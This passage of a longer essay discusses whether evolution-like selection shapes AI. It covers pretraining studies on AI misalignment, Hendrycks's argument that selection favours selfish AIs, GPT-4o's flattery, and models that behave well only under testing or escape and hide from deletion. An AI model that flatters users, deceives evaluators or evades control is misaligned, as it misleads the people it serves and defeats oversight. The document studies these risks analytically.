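Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights and on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text from which they had filtered most discussion of AI, which removed about 9 per cent of the original. They trained others on ordinary text plus millions of invented documents in which AIs behaved either badly or well.

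The models then answered thousands of questions, each with one good option and one bad one. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before and after the same post-training, using prompts that described the model as an AI.

| Training text | Before post-training | After post-training |
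|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 31.4% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% |
| Bad AIs added only at the end | 73.5% | 47.5% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% |

Random choice would produce the bad option half the time, so the 50.8 per cent may reflect chance more than a preference for that option. Chance is a less plausible explanation for the 73.5 per cent. Documents about bad AIs in the last 1 per cent of training raised the rate 29 percentage points above the ordinary model's. Post-training removed more than three quarters of that increase, leaving a gap of 6.5 points. The good documents lowered the rate by about 36 points, and about four fifths of that reduction remained after post-training.

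Surprisingly, the model trained on text about bad AIs throughout its training ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has been trained on many examples of it. If so, removing every dark story about AI from the training data could make bad behaviour harder to train out.

They had written the documents to match many of the test questions, which would exaggerate the effects. Even on questions with no matching documents, the good documents lowered the rate before post-training from 40 to 6 per cent, and the late bad ones raised it to 68. The models were small, there was only one training run of each kind, and the post-training didn't include reinforcement learning, which frontier developers use heavily.

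Later work suggests that more demanding post-training can remove much more. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional charter for dispatching trading ships, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured money cut this to 13 per cent, although the model still praised the charter when asked. With one form of reinforcement learning, the documents made a difference of only about 8 points.

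Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, also found that documents could change a model's statements more easily than its behavior. They gave models documents that described cheating on training tasks as acceptable. The models then described cheating favorably, but they still became broadly misaligned once they learned to cheat. Documents could create a new association but did not easily replace an existing one.

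The evidence on fiction is mixed. Tice and colleagues found that stories about kind AIs helped much less than plain documents about AIs in dangerous situations, possibly because so much of a story is scenery and plot. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that stories about admirable AIs, together with documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, improved behaviour in situations unlike those in the stories. Anthropic's models are much larger, which might explain the difference.

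The characters that influence a model can also be human. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on 6,000 stories about people, and the assistant took on traits of the human characters it resembled. Removing every story about robots from the training data would still leave human villains such as Iago and Lady Macbeth.

### Scoring predictions that models have read

The old predictions are now part of this inheritance. *Erewhon*, *The Machine Stops* and *R.U.R.* are all free online, as are many discussions of them, so most large models have probably been trained on all three. If a model resists a shutdown, the writers who warned of rebellious machines may have been right about machines, or their warnings may have helped cause the behavior. Under the scoring rule, a prediction that comes true because a model was trained on it deserves less credit, since none of these writers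 gave that reason.

No single old book is likely to have had much effect. Tice and colleagues added about 5 billion tokens of invented documents during pretraining, roughly as much text as 50,000 novels the length of *Erewhon*. The genre as a whole may have had more effect, because it includes a century of films, stories and arguments that repeat the same plot. Butler would then have contributed mostly through the writers he influenced.

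The problem affects only some of the twelve claims. Reading that machines will reproduce doesn't teach a model to polish a mirror for ASML, and a blackout would harm people whatever models had read. Predictions about what machines will want, or whether they will try to gain power over people, are much harder to score. The cleanest test would be to train a capable model without any text about thinking machines, give it the usual post-training and see whether it still resisted a shutdown. Tice and colleagues' models cost about $35,000 each to train, and a model capable enough for this test would cost far more, but a frontier developer could afford it.

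## Who decides which models survive

In his 1863 letter, Butler wrote that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for plants and animals. He included the remark in a list of research topics that he said he knew too little to pursue, so he never explained it. Taken literally, it means that people keep the machines that serve them and drop the rest, as a farmer does with sheep. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the letter, in which machines that people chose for their obedience end up ruling.

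Turing (1950) made a more exact comparison when he proposed building a thinking machine by writing a program for a child's mind and then teaching it. The first attempt would probably be poor, so an experimenter would have to try one child machine after another and see which learned best. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes to the structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. Turing hoped this would be faster than evolution, because an intelligent experimenter doesn't have to wait for survival to reveal an advantage, and one who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

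Turing also expected that the teacher would often know very little about what went on inside the machine. This is largely true of language models, so developers mostly have to judge a model by what it does.

### Four levels of choice

Turing imagined one experimenter, but today several groups of people affect which models survive, and they choose between different things.

| Choice | What varies | What carries over | Do Lewontin's conditions hold? |
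|---|---|---|---|
| Training updates | A model's answers to a task | The adjusted weights | For ways of answering, but not for models |
| A developer's choice of version | Candidate models | Weights, data and methods | Yes, in a very small population |
| Users' choice of product | Competing models | Everything in a copy, much less in a successor | Yes, but heredity is loose |
| Competition between companies and states | Goals, rules and methods | Staff, money and habits | Only weakly |

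Pretraining has no population to select from. Reinforcement learning is closer to selection, because it makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common within a single model. For example, a model that flatters the user in 30 answers out of 100 might do so in 35 after an update, if its raters like flattery.

When a developer trains several candidates, releases one and builds the next model from it, all of Lewontin's conditions hold. Customers then choose among the released models. If they switch to a model, its developer runs more copies of it and has more money to train a successor. The developer decides how closely that successor resembles the old model.

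Companies and states also differ in how cautious they are, and some grow at the expense of others. But there are few of them, they rarely disappear, and they hardly ever produce new ones. They copy each other too, which reduces the differences that selection would act on.

### Why selection might favour selfish models

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known argument that people will lose control of these choices. Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may become a dominant force in AI development. If so, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish. Some developers might build kind AIs, but he expects less kind AIs to outcompete the kind ones.

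Hendrycks uses Lewontin's conditions to support his claim about AI development. He argues that AI agents will differ because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. New agents will resemble old ones, even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse data and designs that worked. Some agents will also spread more widely than others, as some web browsers have. Google's Chrome won users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft later built a browser on Chrome's technology, so the design spread even though browsers don't reproduce.

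All this could happen with people firmly in charge, so the argument also relies on competition to weaken their control. Hendrycks expects companies to remove human checks because checking is slow, and the theory of gradual disempowerment includes a similar prediction. Once AIs design their own successors, people lose influence over the next generation too. He thinks several generations of AI could pass in minutes, compared with decades for one human generation.

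Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males. The mother is then ready to mate again sooner, so genes for killing cubs spread. Similarly, a selfish AI might have the instruction "don't get caught breaking the law", while a more scrupulous one has "don't break the law". Hendrycks expects the selfish AI to do better because it has more options.

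Whether a cheating trading agent does better than an honest one depends on law enforcement as well as the market. Suppose an honest agent makes 10 per cent a year for its owner, and one that cheats when it expects to get away with it makes 12 per cent. If regulators catch and close down 1 per cent of the cheating agents each year, the total money managed by cheating agents still grows by 10.9 per cent a year and slowly overtakes the money managed by honest ones. If regulators catch 3 per cent, it grows by only 8.6 per cent and falls behind.

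The definition of selfishness is also very broad. Hendrycks writes that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, says the same of an AI that helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret. By this definition, tractors were selfish when they replaced ploughmen. A model that spreads by doing people's jobs won't necessarily lie to them or resist shutdown, the traits that make his conclusion alarming.

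### Kaczynski's competing systems

Kaczynski applied natural selection to organisations. In *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016), he defined a self-propagating system as one that tends to promote its own survival and propagation. Organisms, companies, nations and political movements are all examples. He argued that selection favours systems that pursue short-term advantage with little regard for the long term.

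He gives the example of a forested region divided among rival kingdoms. A kingdom that clears more land can feed more people and raise a bigger army, so it defeats neighbours that keep their trees. Eventually the forest is gone and all the kingdoms suffer. In the past, he thought, such disasters stayed local because slow transport and communication limited how far any system could extend. Modern technology removes that limit, so power collects in a few worldwide systems whose competition could ruin the whole planet. He expected these systems to stop looking after people once people were no longer useful to them.

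Real forests have sometimes fared better. In Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns (1603–1868), the authorities restricted logging and people later replanted on a large scale. But the shoguns had ended the wars between Japan's lords, so no lord had to strip his land to pay for an army. Kaczynski could therefore claim the case as support, since no comparable authority governs the world. Even without one, governments used the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to phase out most of the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, although affordable substitutes made this much easier than giving up a lead in AI would be.

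### The case for domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but deny that this tells us much. They point out that dog breeding also meets the conditions, and that breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient. Aggressive dogs often leave no offspring because people kill them or stop them from breeding.

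They accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI meets a minimal definition, which also covers selective breeding, and then predicts selfishness, which we should expect only when selection is blind. They think the difference depends on who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, since most of them choose their own mates. AI models are fully domesticated so far, because people decide which ones to build, copy and release. GPT-5, for example, didn't emerge from GPT-4 competing in the wild with altered copies of itself.

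Boudry and Friederich claim only that a domesticated AI's traits depend on what its breeders want, not that such an AI is safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill.

The obvious objection is that competition can produce results no breeder wants. They answer with aviation and nuclear power, which both became safer despite competition between companies and countries. Passengers want to survive, regulators set standards, and an airline that neglects safety may not last. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. The comparison works best for harm that everyone can see, such as a plane crash. A person who gets slightly worse advice from a model every day may never find out.

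Another objection is that developers can't carefully breed what they don't understand. Boudry and Friederich reply that farmers bred crops and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. They admit that breeding sometimes went wrong, as with potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. In the 1960s, American breeders released the Lenape, a potato that made excellent crisps, but withdrew it a few years later because it contained too much of a natural toxin. The breeders hadn't selected for the toxin, so breeding can produce harmful traits by accident, even in organisms that aren't selfish.

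An intelligent model might also work out what its developers select for and pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich say that such a model would already have to be selfish, so the objection is circular. Selection could produce the trait only if deception built up over many generations without developers noticing and acting against it.

Selection can still preserve deception that arose in some other way. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate models behave well only when someone is testing them, and 10 of these hide it skilfully. Testing removes the 90 clumsy ones, which cuts the share of deceivers from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent. This is a big improvement, but repeating the same test won't remove the 10 skilful deceivers that remain.

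### Separating selection from design

George Price, an American who had trained as a chemist, published an equation in 1970 that separates the effects of selection from changes within each lineage. It can be written as:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is a trait, such as how much a model flatters its users, and z̄ is its average across the population. Each model's growth, w, is its new market share divided by its old one. Δz is the change in the trait from a model to its successor. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if models with more of the trait gain share. The expectation, E(wΔz), is the average of Δz, with models that gained share counting for more. Both terms use the old shares as weights.

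Suppose three models have these invented shares and flattery scores, and that each developer then retrains its model to flatter less.

| Model | Old share | New share | Growth | Flattery | Successor's flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 30% | 33% | 1.10 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| C | 20% | 27% | 1.35 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

With the old shares, average flattery is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.34. Users then move towards the more flattering models, and the new shares raise the average to 0.374. No model has changed yet, so the whole rise of 0.034 comes from selection, and it equals the covariance. Retraining then lowers every score by 0.1 and the average to 0.274. The total change is 0.034 − 0.1 = −0.066.

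In this example, design has a much larger effect than selection. But retraining did not change the differences between the models, so users who like flattery still have a reason to move to C. If the three models keep growing at the same relative rates, selection will add about 0.034 to the average again in the next round, and the developers will have to cut at least that much to keep the average from rising. If C's developer had refused to retrain, the average would have been 0.301, and the gap between C and its rivals would have been wider.

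Hendrycks cites the Price equation to show that evolution needs neither genes nor reproduction. He is right, but the equation holds for any change in an average, including one that a developer orders, so it can't show whether selection is blind. It does make part of the disagreement measurable. Someone could track a trait such as flattery or deception across all the leading models for several years and calculate how much of the change came from users switching between models and how much from developers altering them.

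### Flattery

Users' choices and a developer's judgment have conflicted most clearly over flattery. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version praised almost anything users told it. The company began to withdraw it a few days later. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. In trials, users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

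Boudry and Friederich mention Darwin's "unconscious selection", which fits this case well. In unconscious selection, people change a breed without meaning to, by keeping the animals they like best. Each person who clicked the thumbs-up was approving one pleasant answer, without asking for a model that flatters users. The domestication argument relies on breeders who look ahead, but for a while the breeders here were millions of people who considered only the answer in front of them.

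In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. They then ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

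The covariance in the example roughly measures people's willingness to use a model again, although people don't always do what they say they will. The experiments were also too short to show whether people tire of flattery, but they suggest that a developer who removes it may lose some customers to one who doesn't.

Users can also campaign to keep a particular model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users protested, some as if they had lost a friend, and the company quickly restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite more protests, saying that only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Many of the model's supporters valued its warmth or writing style, so flattery doesn't fully explain its appeal.

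Hendrycks predicted that especially savvy agents would work their way into users' personal lives and so become harder to deactivate. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o planned this, but users' attachment to it kept it in ChatGPT for another six months before OpenAI switched it off.

Butler's remark about usefulness is therefore roughly right, though the machines people like and keep aren't always the ones that help them most. It deserves little credit as a forecast, because hardly anyone in 1863 would have expected people to keep useless machines.

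### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, published by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry in April 2026, is a newer version of Hendrycks's warning that puts less weight on markets. It asks when AI systems could begin to evolve in the Darwinian sense. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment with nobody in control. Evolvable AI could improve itself by design instead of waiting for lucky mutations, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute involved in the work.

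Müller and colleagues think the comparison with farm animals is falsely reassuring. Farmers select for milk or coat colour, which don't affect how easy an animal is to control. AI developers select for intelligence, which is what lets people control animals. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that programmers have been selecting chess programs for ability for decades, and that these programs beat every grandmaster but are no harder to control. This is weak evidence about agents that can use the internet, since a chess program can only choose moves.

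They also argue that control is no longer centralized. Thousands of hobbyists, companies and criminals can alter models with published weights, and some of them will select for the ability to hold people's attention or get past filters. Boudry answers that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, most without an overall plan. He thinks one selfish type is less likely to take over because different breeders want different things. He would compare someone who breeds an addictive chatbot to a tobacco company, whose products do harm because of what people want from them.

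This is a fair answer about selfishness, but it doesn't rule out every shared trait. Breeders who disagree about almost everything else may still all favour flattery because their customers do, and having more breeders wouldn't change that.

The two sides continued the argument in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) stress in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders judge an AI by its behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare disasters. Simple arithmetic supports the second point. A model with a serious failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing 10,000 independent tests. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 30,000 serious failures a day.

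Müller and colleagues also argue that policy should be based on the worst risks experts consider possible, because the worst outcome is the collapse of society. This could justify almost any restriction, since some expert can usually imagine a catastrophe. The precautionary principle they quote, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, is more modest and covers only cost-effective measures. A ban on releasing AI that can replicate without supervision would probably meet that standard, and Boudry supports one too.

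They still dispute how close such AI is and how bad it would be. Müller and colleagues cite laboratory tests of self-copying, including one on a network that the researchers had left easy to attack. Boudry thinks AI will probably escape human control at some point, by accident or because someone releases it deliberately. If it does, he expects a long contest with no final winner, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software.

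Both sides agree that attempts to destroy such AI would change it. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) notes that smallpox is the only human infectious disease people have eradicated. Suppose a million copies of a model are loose and 100 of them are good at hiding. Each week, defenders delete 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and half of the good hiders, and each survivor then becomes four copies.

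| Week | Ordinary copies | Good hiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 39,996 | 200 | 40,196 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 64 | 800 | 864 |
| 4 | 3 | 1,600 | 1,603 |

For three weeks, the campaign seems to be working well. Then the number of copies starts to rise, because almost all the remaining ones are good at hiding. The defenders could still win if they studied the survivors and found a way to delete more than three quarters of them each week.

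People can have partial control over which models survive, as when they release a model that then sets up altered copies of itself. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, therefore ask for measurable thresholds that regulators could use to judge when a system has become too evolvable. One simple measure would be the share of new copies and versions that a person approved. That share is close to 100 per cent for frontier models today, and a steady fall would be an early warning.

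### People and machines as one unit

In all these accounts, machines evolve separately from people, whether as livestock or as rivals. Some biologists ask whether the two could become one evolving unit, as separate organisms have before. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from free-living bacteria but now reproduce only as part of the cells that contain them.

*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes three ways AI and people might become more closely linked. Large AI systems could shape human evolution without reproducing themselves. AI lineages that do reproduce could form partnerships with people, as bacteria did with their host cells. Or parents could pass AI on to their children as part of what a child needs in order to develop.

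Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit the description of systems that don't reproduce. They persist, and developers retrain and update them, so improvements carry over from one version to the next. He calls this non-Darwinian and compares it to the inheritance of acquired traits. Hendrycks would describe the same process as natural selection, because his definition requires only that new versions resemble old ones. They agree about what happens to the models and disagree mostly about what to call it. The choice of term matters if someone goes on to predict selfishness, since the usual examples of selfish behaviour come from organisms that reproduce.

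Rainey also gives a biological example of a product that escapes from its makers. A few cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish spread from one animal to another. Each began as an animal's own cells, which became a separate lineage and evolved in ways that harmed its hosts. These cancers are a closer analogy for a runaway model than a stray cat is, because they come from within the lineage they harm.

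In 1865, Butler came close to the idea of inheriting AI. He wrote that people are the children of "the plough, the spade, and the ship" as well as of their parents, and that natural selection had preserved these new limbs as part of human society. GPT-4o lasted 21 months in ChatGPT, and about 15 models with that lifespan would fit into one human generation, so a child could hardly inherit her parents' model, though she might inherit their data or an account with the same company. For natural selection to work on families and their AI together, families with better AI would also need to have more surviving children, and there is no good evidence that they do.

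Even if people and AI came to reproduce as a unit, they might not form a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation they would need to form one.

### A few breeders

A strict count of frontier developers might include only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A looser one would add Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, for a total of about ten. The lead can change within weeks. On the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied on 7 September 2026. By the end of the month, a newer Anthropic model scored five points higher than both.

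With so few developers, selection is more deliberate and regulators have fewer companies to watch. But the developers are also more likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose four developers each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a certain flaw. If they work independently, the chance that all four miss it is 1 in 10,000. If they all use the same data and tests, it could be as high as 1 in 10. Distillation adds to the problem by passing traits from one company's model to another's.

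Their control also doesn't last long. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the best models with published weights were about a year behind the best closed ones. A year later, using a different measure, it put the average gap at about three months. The measures aren't directly comparable, but on either estimate, abilities that only a few companies have today will be available to thousands of amateur breeders fairly soon.

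Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg studied what those breeders do in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), tracing family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where people share models and modify each other's. Models from the same family resembled each other, which shows heredity, but two models with the same parent tended to be more alike than either was to the parent.

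Random mutation would usually make two offspring more like their parent than like each other. If each changes one of the parent's hundred traits at random, each differs from the parent in one trait, but the two nearly always differ from each other in two. If both make the same change, they are identical to each other and differ from the parent. On Hugging Face, people tend to alter models in the same directions, for example from several languages to English only. So even in the least centralised part of AI, changes look more like the work of Turing's experimenter than like random mutation.

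The same study gives some support to Müller and colleagues. Licences tended to become more permissive down the family tree, often in breach of the original model's terms, so the first developer's rules have little effect after a few steps. The study mostly measured labels and descriptions that people attached to the models, so it provides little evidence about whether the models' behaviour became more selfish or more docile.

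Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and, in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, "absolute and complete". Taken literally, this would probably end the publication of model weights. It would make escapes less likely but also give the remaining companies, and the governments that license them, a great deal of power over everyone else.

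### Agreeing to slow down

The few leading AI companies could also agree to slow development. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed this in "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026). He called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the companies to coordinate their pace, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to do the same. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a coordinated slowdown.

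Kaczynski's forest kingdoms lacked an agreement of this sort, which is easier to reach when there are few parties. Five companies form 10 pairs that have to trust each other, while 50 form 1,225. Competition law generally restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce, so the companies might need a government's permission.

The proposal for evaluators may matter most, because it would help make a slowdown enforceable. Suppose a secret training run takes four months. Without outside evaluators, rivals may not learn of it until the new model comes out, and by then the company that cheated has its lead. An evaluator who notices within two weeks gives the others time to respond before they have lost much. Each company can then wait, because it no longer has to assume that the others are cheating. The evaluators would need access to the company's computers and freedom to report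 what they found.

A deal between American companies alone would leave out Chinese developers, including those who publish their models' weights. If open models are three months behind the frontier, a six-month pause there might be long enough for them to catch up. But their progress might also slow, because some of them are trained on the frontier models' answers.

Governments have so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press reported that Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Neither government has agreed to limit how fast its companies develop new models.

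## Why digital evolution did not produce today's AI

Alfred Marshall's paper "Ye Machine", from about 1867, described a machine that would learn and whose descendants would evolve. Researchers have since built a version of the learning machine. They also spent decades trying to evolve lifelike programs inside computers, but today's most capable AI did not come from that work.

*Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on the early history of machine evolution, describes Marshall's machine, which had sensors, limbs and a brain made of wheels. When two wheels turned at the same time, the machine joined them with a loose band, which tightened each time they turned together again. If one wheel turned later, the band turned the other too, unless something resisted and the band slipped. A machine that had often felt heat when it saw a flame might come to pull back from any flame it saw. Marshall also let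 the machine learn from the good and bad results of its actions, and gave it a second layer of wheels, the "Cerebrum", for thinking about future events.

The weights in a neural network do much the same job as Marshall's bands, because they set how strongly activity in one part affects another. The learning rule is different, since the bands tightened when two wheels moved together, whereas training changes a language model's weights in whatever direction reduces its errors. Still, Marshall deserves a lot of credit for this half of his idea, because hardly anyone in the 1860s would have expected a machine to learn by adjusting the strength of its connections.

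Marshall also supposed that the machine "might make others like itself". Its descendants would differ slightly by accident, and those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest. He thought natural selection could then lead them to develop cooperation, sympathy and moral character.

### Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described the best-known attempt to start natural selection among computer programs. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, built a simulated computer called Tierra and wrote one program for it, the "ancestor", which had 80 instructions and could only copy itself. Tierra works as follows:

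1. A program looks for the markers at its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to find its length.
2. It obtains a free block of memory of that length and copies itself there, one instruction at a time.
3. The copy becomes a separate program. Tierra runs every program for a short turn, over and over.
4. Tierra flips a random bit about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so between 3 and 8 per cent of the ancestor's copies contain a copying error. It also flips bits elsewhere in memory, but less often.
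5. The memory holds 60,000 instructions. When it is 80 per cent full, a "reaper" starts deleting the programs at the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom, and a program moves up when it makes errors, so the oldest and faultiest tend to go first.

Tierra does not score its programs. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that he had predefined only the physics and chemistry of their universe.

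Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. One kind arose when a single flipped bit made the marker in the middle of a program look like the marker at its end. The program then measured its length as 45 instead of 80 and copied only its first 45 instructions. The offspring lacked the instructions for copying, but it could use a neighbour's because Tierra let programs run each other's code. Its shorter length let it reproduce faster.

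Some programs of 79 instructions then evolved resistance to these parasites, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved a way around it. Other programs, which Ray called hyper-parasites, took control of any parasite that used their code and made it copy them instead of itself. They drove the parasites extinct. Some of the hyper-parasites' descendants could reproduce only in groups, which cheats then invaded.

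Ray hoped to set off something like the Cambrian explosion, in which dozens of major groups of animals appeared within a geologically short time. He thought that selection by people "can never be as creative as natural selection", because programs that copy themselves would evolve ways to exploit each other that nobody would have thought of. The parasites support that claim, but the explosion never came. The programs mostly became better at copying themselves, which was all that selection rewarded. They often did this by getting shorter, and one later program copied itself with 22 instructions.

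Avida, a successor to Tierra, gives programs more running time if they perform logical operations. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues used it to study how programs evolve a difficult operation, which compares two numbers and marks the bits that match. When Avida also rewarded simpler operations, the difficult one evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When it rewarded only the difficult one, that operation evolved in none of 50 populations. Evolution could therefore produce a fairly complex skill, but only after people had chosen the skill and rewarded steps towards it.

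### Testing for open-ended evolution

In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) proposed a test of whether evolution in a computer keeps going as it does in nature. They attached a counter to each component of a system, such as a genotype (one exact version of a program or genome) in a simulation or a family of species in the fossil record. The counter rises by one for each unit of time the component exists, so useful innovations tend to build up high counts.

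If three genotypes exist today and have lasted 10, 4 and 1 steps, diversity is 3, total activity is 15 and mean activity is 5. Another statistic, new activity, covers components that have lasted just long enough to suggest that they are useful. A genotype can also last by luck, so the researchers ran a "neutral shadow" beside their simulation. The shadow has births and deaths at the same times, but it picks parents at random. A genotype counts as useful only if it lasts longer than genotypes in the shadow do.

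| Class of evolution | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptation | Bounded | Zero | Zero |
| 2. Bounded adaptation | Bounded | Positive | Bounded |
| 3. Unbounded adaptation | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded |

In class 3, diversity grows without limit, and so does total activity, which is diversity multiplied by mean activity. Bedau and his co-authors put the fossil record of the past half-billion years or so in class 3. They also tested Echo, a simulation by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate. They had picked it as an especially promising candidate, but it did not show the unbounded growth they found in the fossils.

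The comparison is rougher than it looks in the table because it sets families of species against single genotypes. Younger rocks also tend to preserve more fossils, which exaggerates the growth in diversity, and no finite record can prove that growth has no limit. The test doesn't measure complexity or intelligence. In 2001 Alastair Channon reported that his simulation Geb had reached class 3, but its creatures were far less intelligent than animals.

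### Why artificial evolution levels off

One explanation is that the early experiments were too small. Ray's larger computers ran about a million Tierra instructions a minute, or roughly 10 billion a week. The ancestor program needs about 813 instructions to copy itself, so at most about 12 million births could occur in a week. Bacteria on Earth divide about 10^30 times a year.

Computers have since become much faster, but speed hasn't been enough. In a 2024 experiment, researchers ran about 180 billion instructions a minute, as many as Ray's larger machines would have run in four months. Programs that copied themselves appeared within about a minute and changed over time, but they stayed broadly similar.

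Another explanation is that the environment runs out of new challenges. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples from more recent AI. AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks, showed little that was new after about a month of training. POET evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, and will level off once its agents can cross every course the system can produce.

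Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley suggested in 2014 that open-ended evolution has four necessary conditions. Individuals must meet a minimum standard before they reproduce, and evolution must create new ways of meeting it. Individuals must decide for themselves how to interact with the world, and their encoding must not limit how complex they can become. Tierra meets the first condition, since a program has to copy itself before the reaper deletes it. It partly meets the second, because parasites can use each new kind of program. But its programs have little to interact with except other small programs, in a memory that holds a few hundred of them.

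Even evolution that never levelled off might not produce intelligence. Bacteria have been evolving for more than three billion years, and most of their descendants are still bacteria. A company that wants a machine to answer questions needs a method that improves the machine's answers.

### Why gradients won

That method was gradient descent, which developers use to adjust a model's weights in pretraining. It computes which way to change every weight at once, whereas a program that mutates the weights and keeps the better networks has to find good changes by trial and error.

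Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, each either 1 too high or 1 too low. The penalty is the sum of the squared errors, so it starts at 1,000. The gradient for each weight is twice the error, and its sign shows which way to move the weight. A single step that moves every weight by a tenth of its gradient shrinks each error from 1 to 0.8 and reduces the penalty to 640.

Suppose the software instead adds a small random number to every weight and keeps the result only if the penalty falls. Most random changes are nearly useless because they improve about half of the weights and damage the rest. The German engineer Ingo Rechenberg worked out the best possible rate for this kind of problem in the 1970s. With 1,000 weights and mutations of the ideal size, about 27 per cent of trials succeed, and the average trial lowers the penalty from 1,000 to about 999.6. Reaching 640 takes about 1,100 trials.

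The number of trials grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a network with a billion weights would need about 1.1 billion trials. The gradient method would still need one step. Each step takes about as much computation as three trials, because the software has to work backwards through the network as well as forwards, and this ratio hardly changes as networks grow. Real networks are much less tidy than this example, and both methods need many more steps, but random mutation is still at a disadvantage in large networks.

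Evolutionary search does better than gradient descent when there is no useful gradient. A program's text, for example, can only change by whole characters, and a small edit may stop the program from running. NASA engineers used evolution to design an antenna that looks like a bent paper clip, and it flew on three small satellites in 2006. They needed only a simulation that could score each shape. Evolution can also keep many different designs at once, which helps when the route to a good design passes through worse ones.

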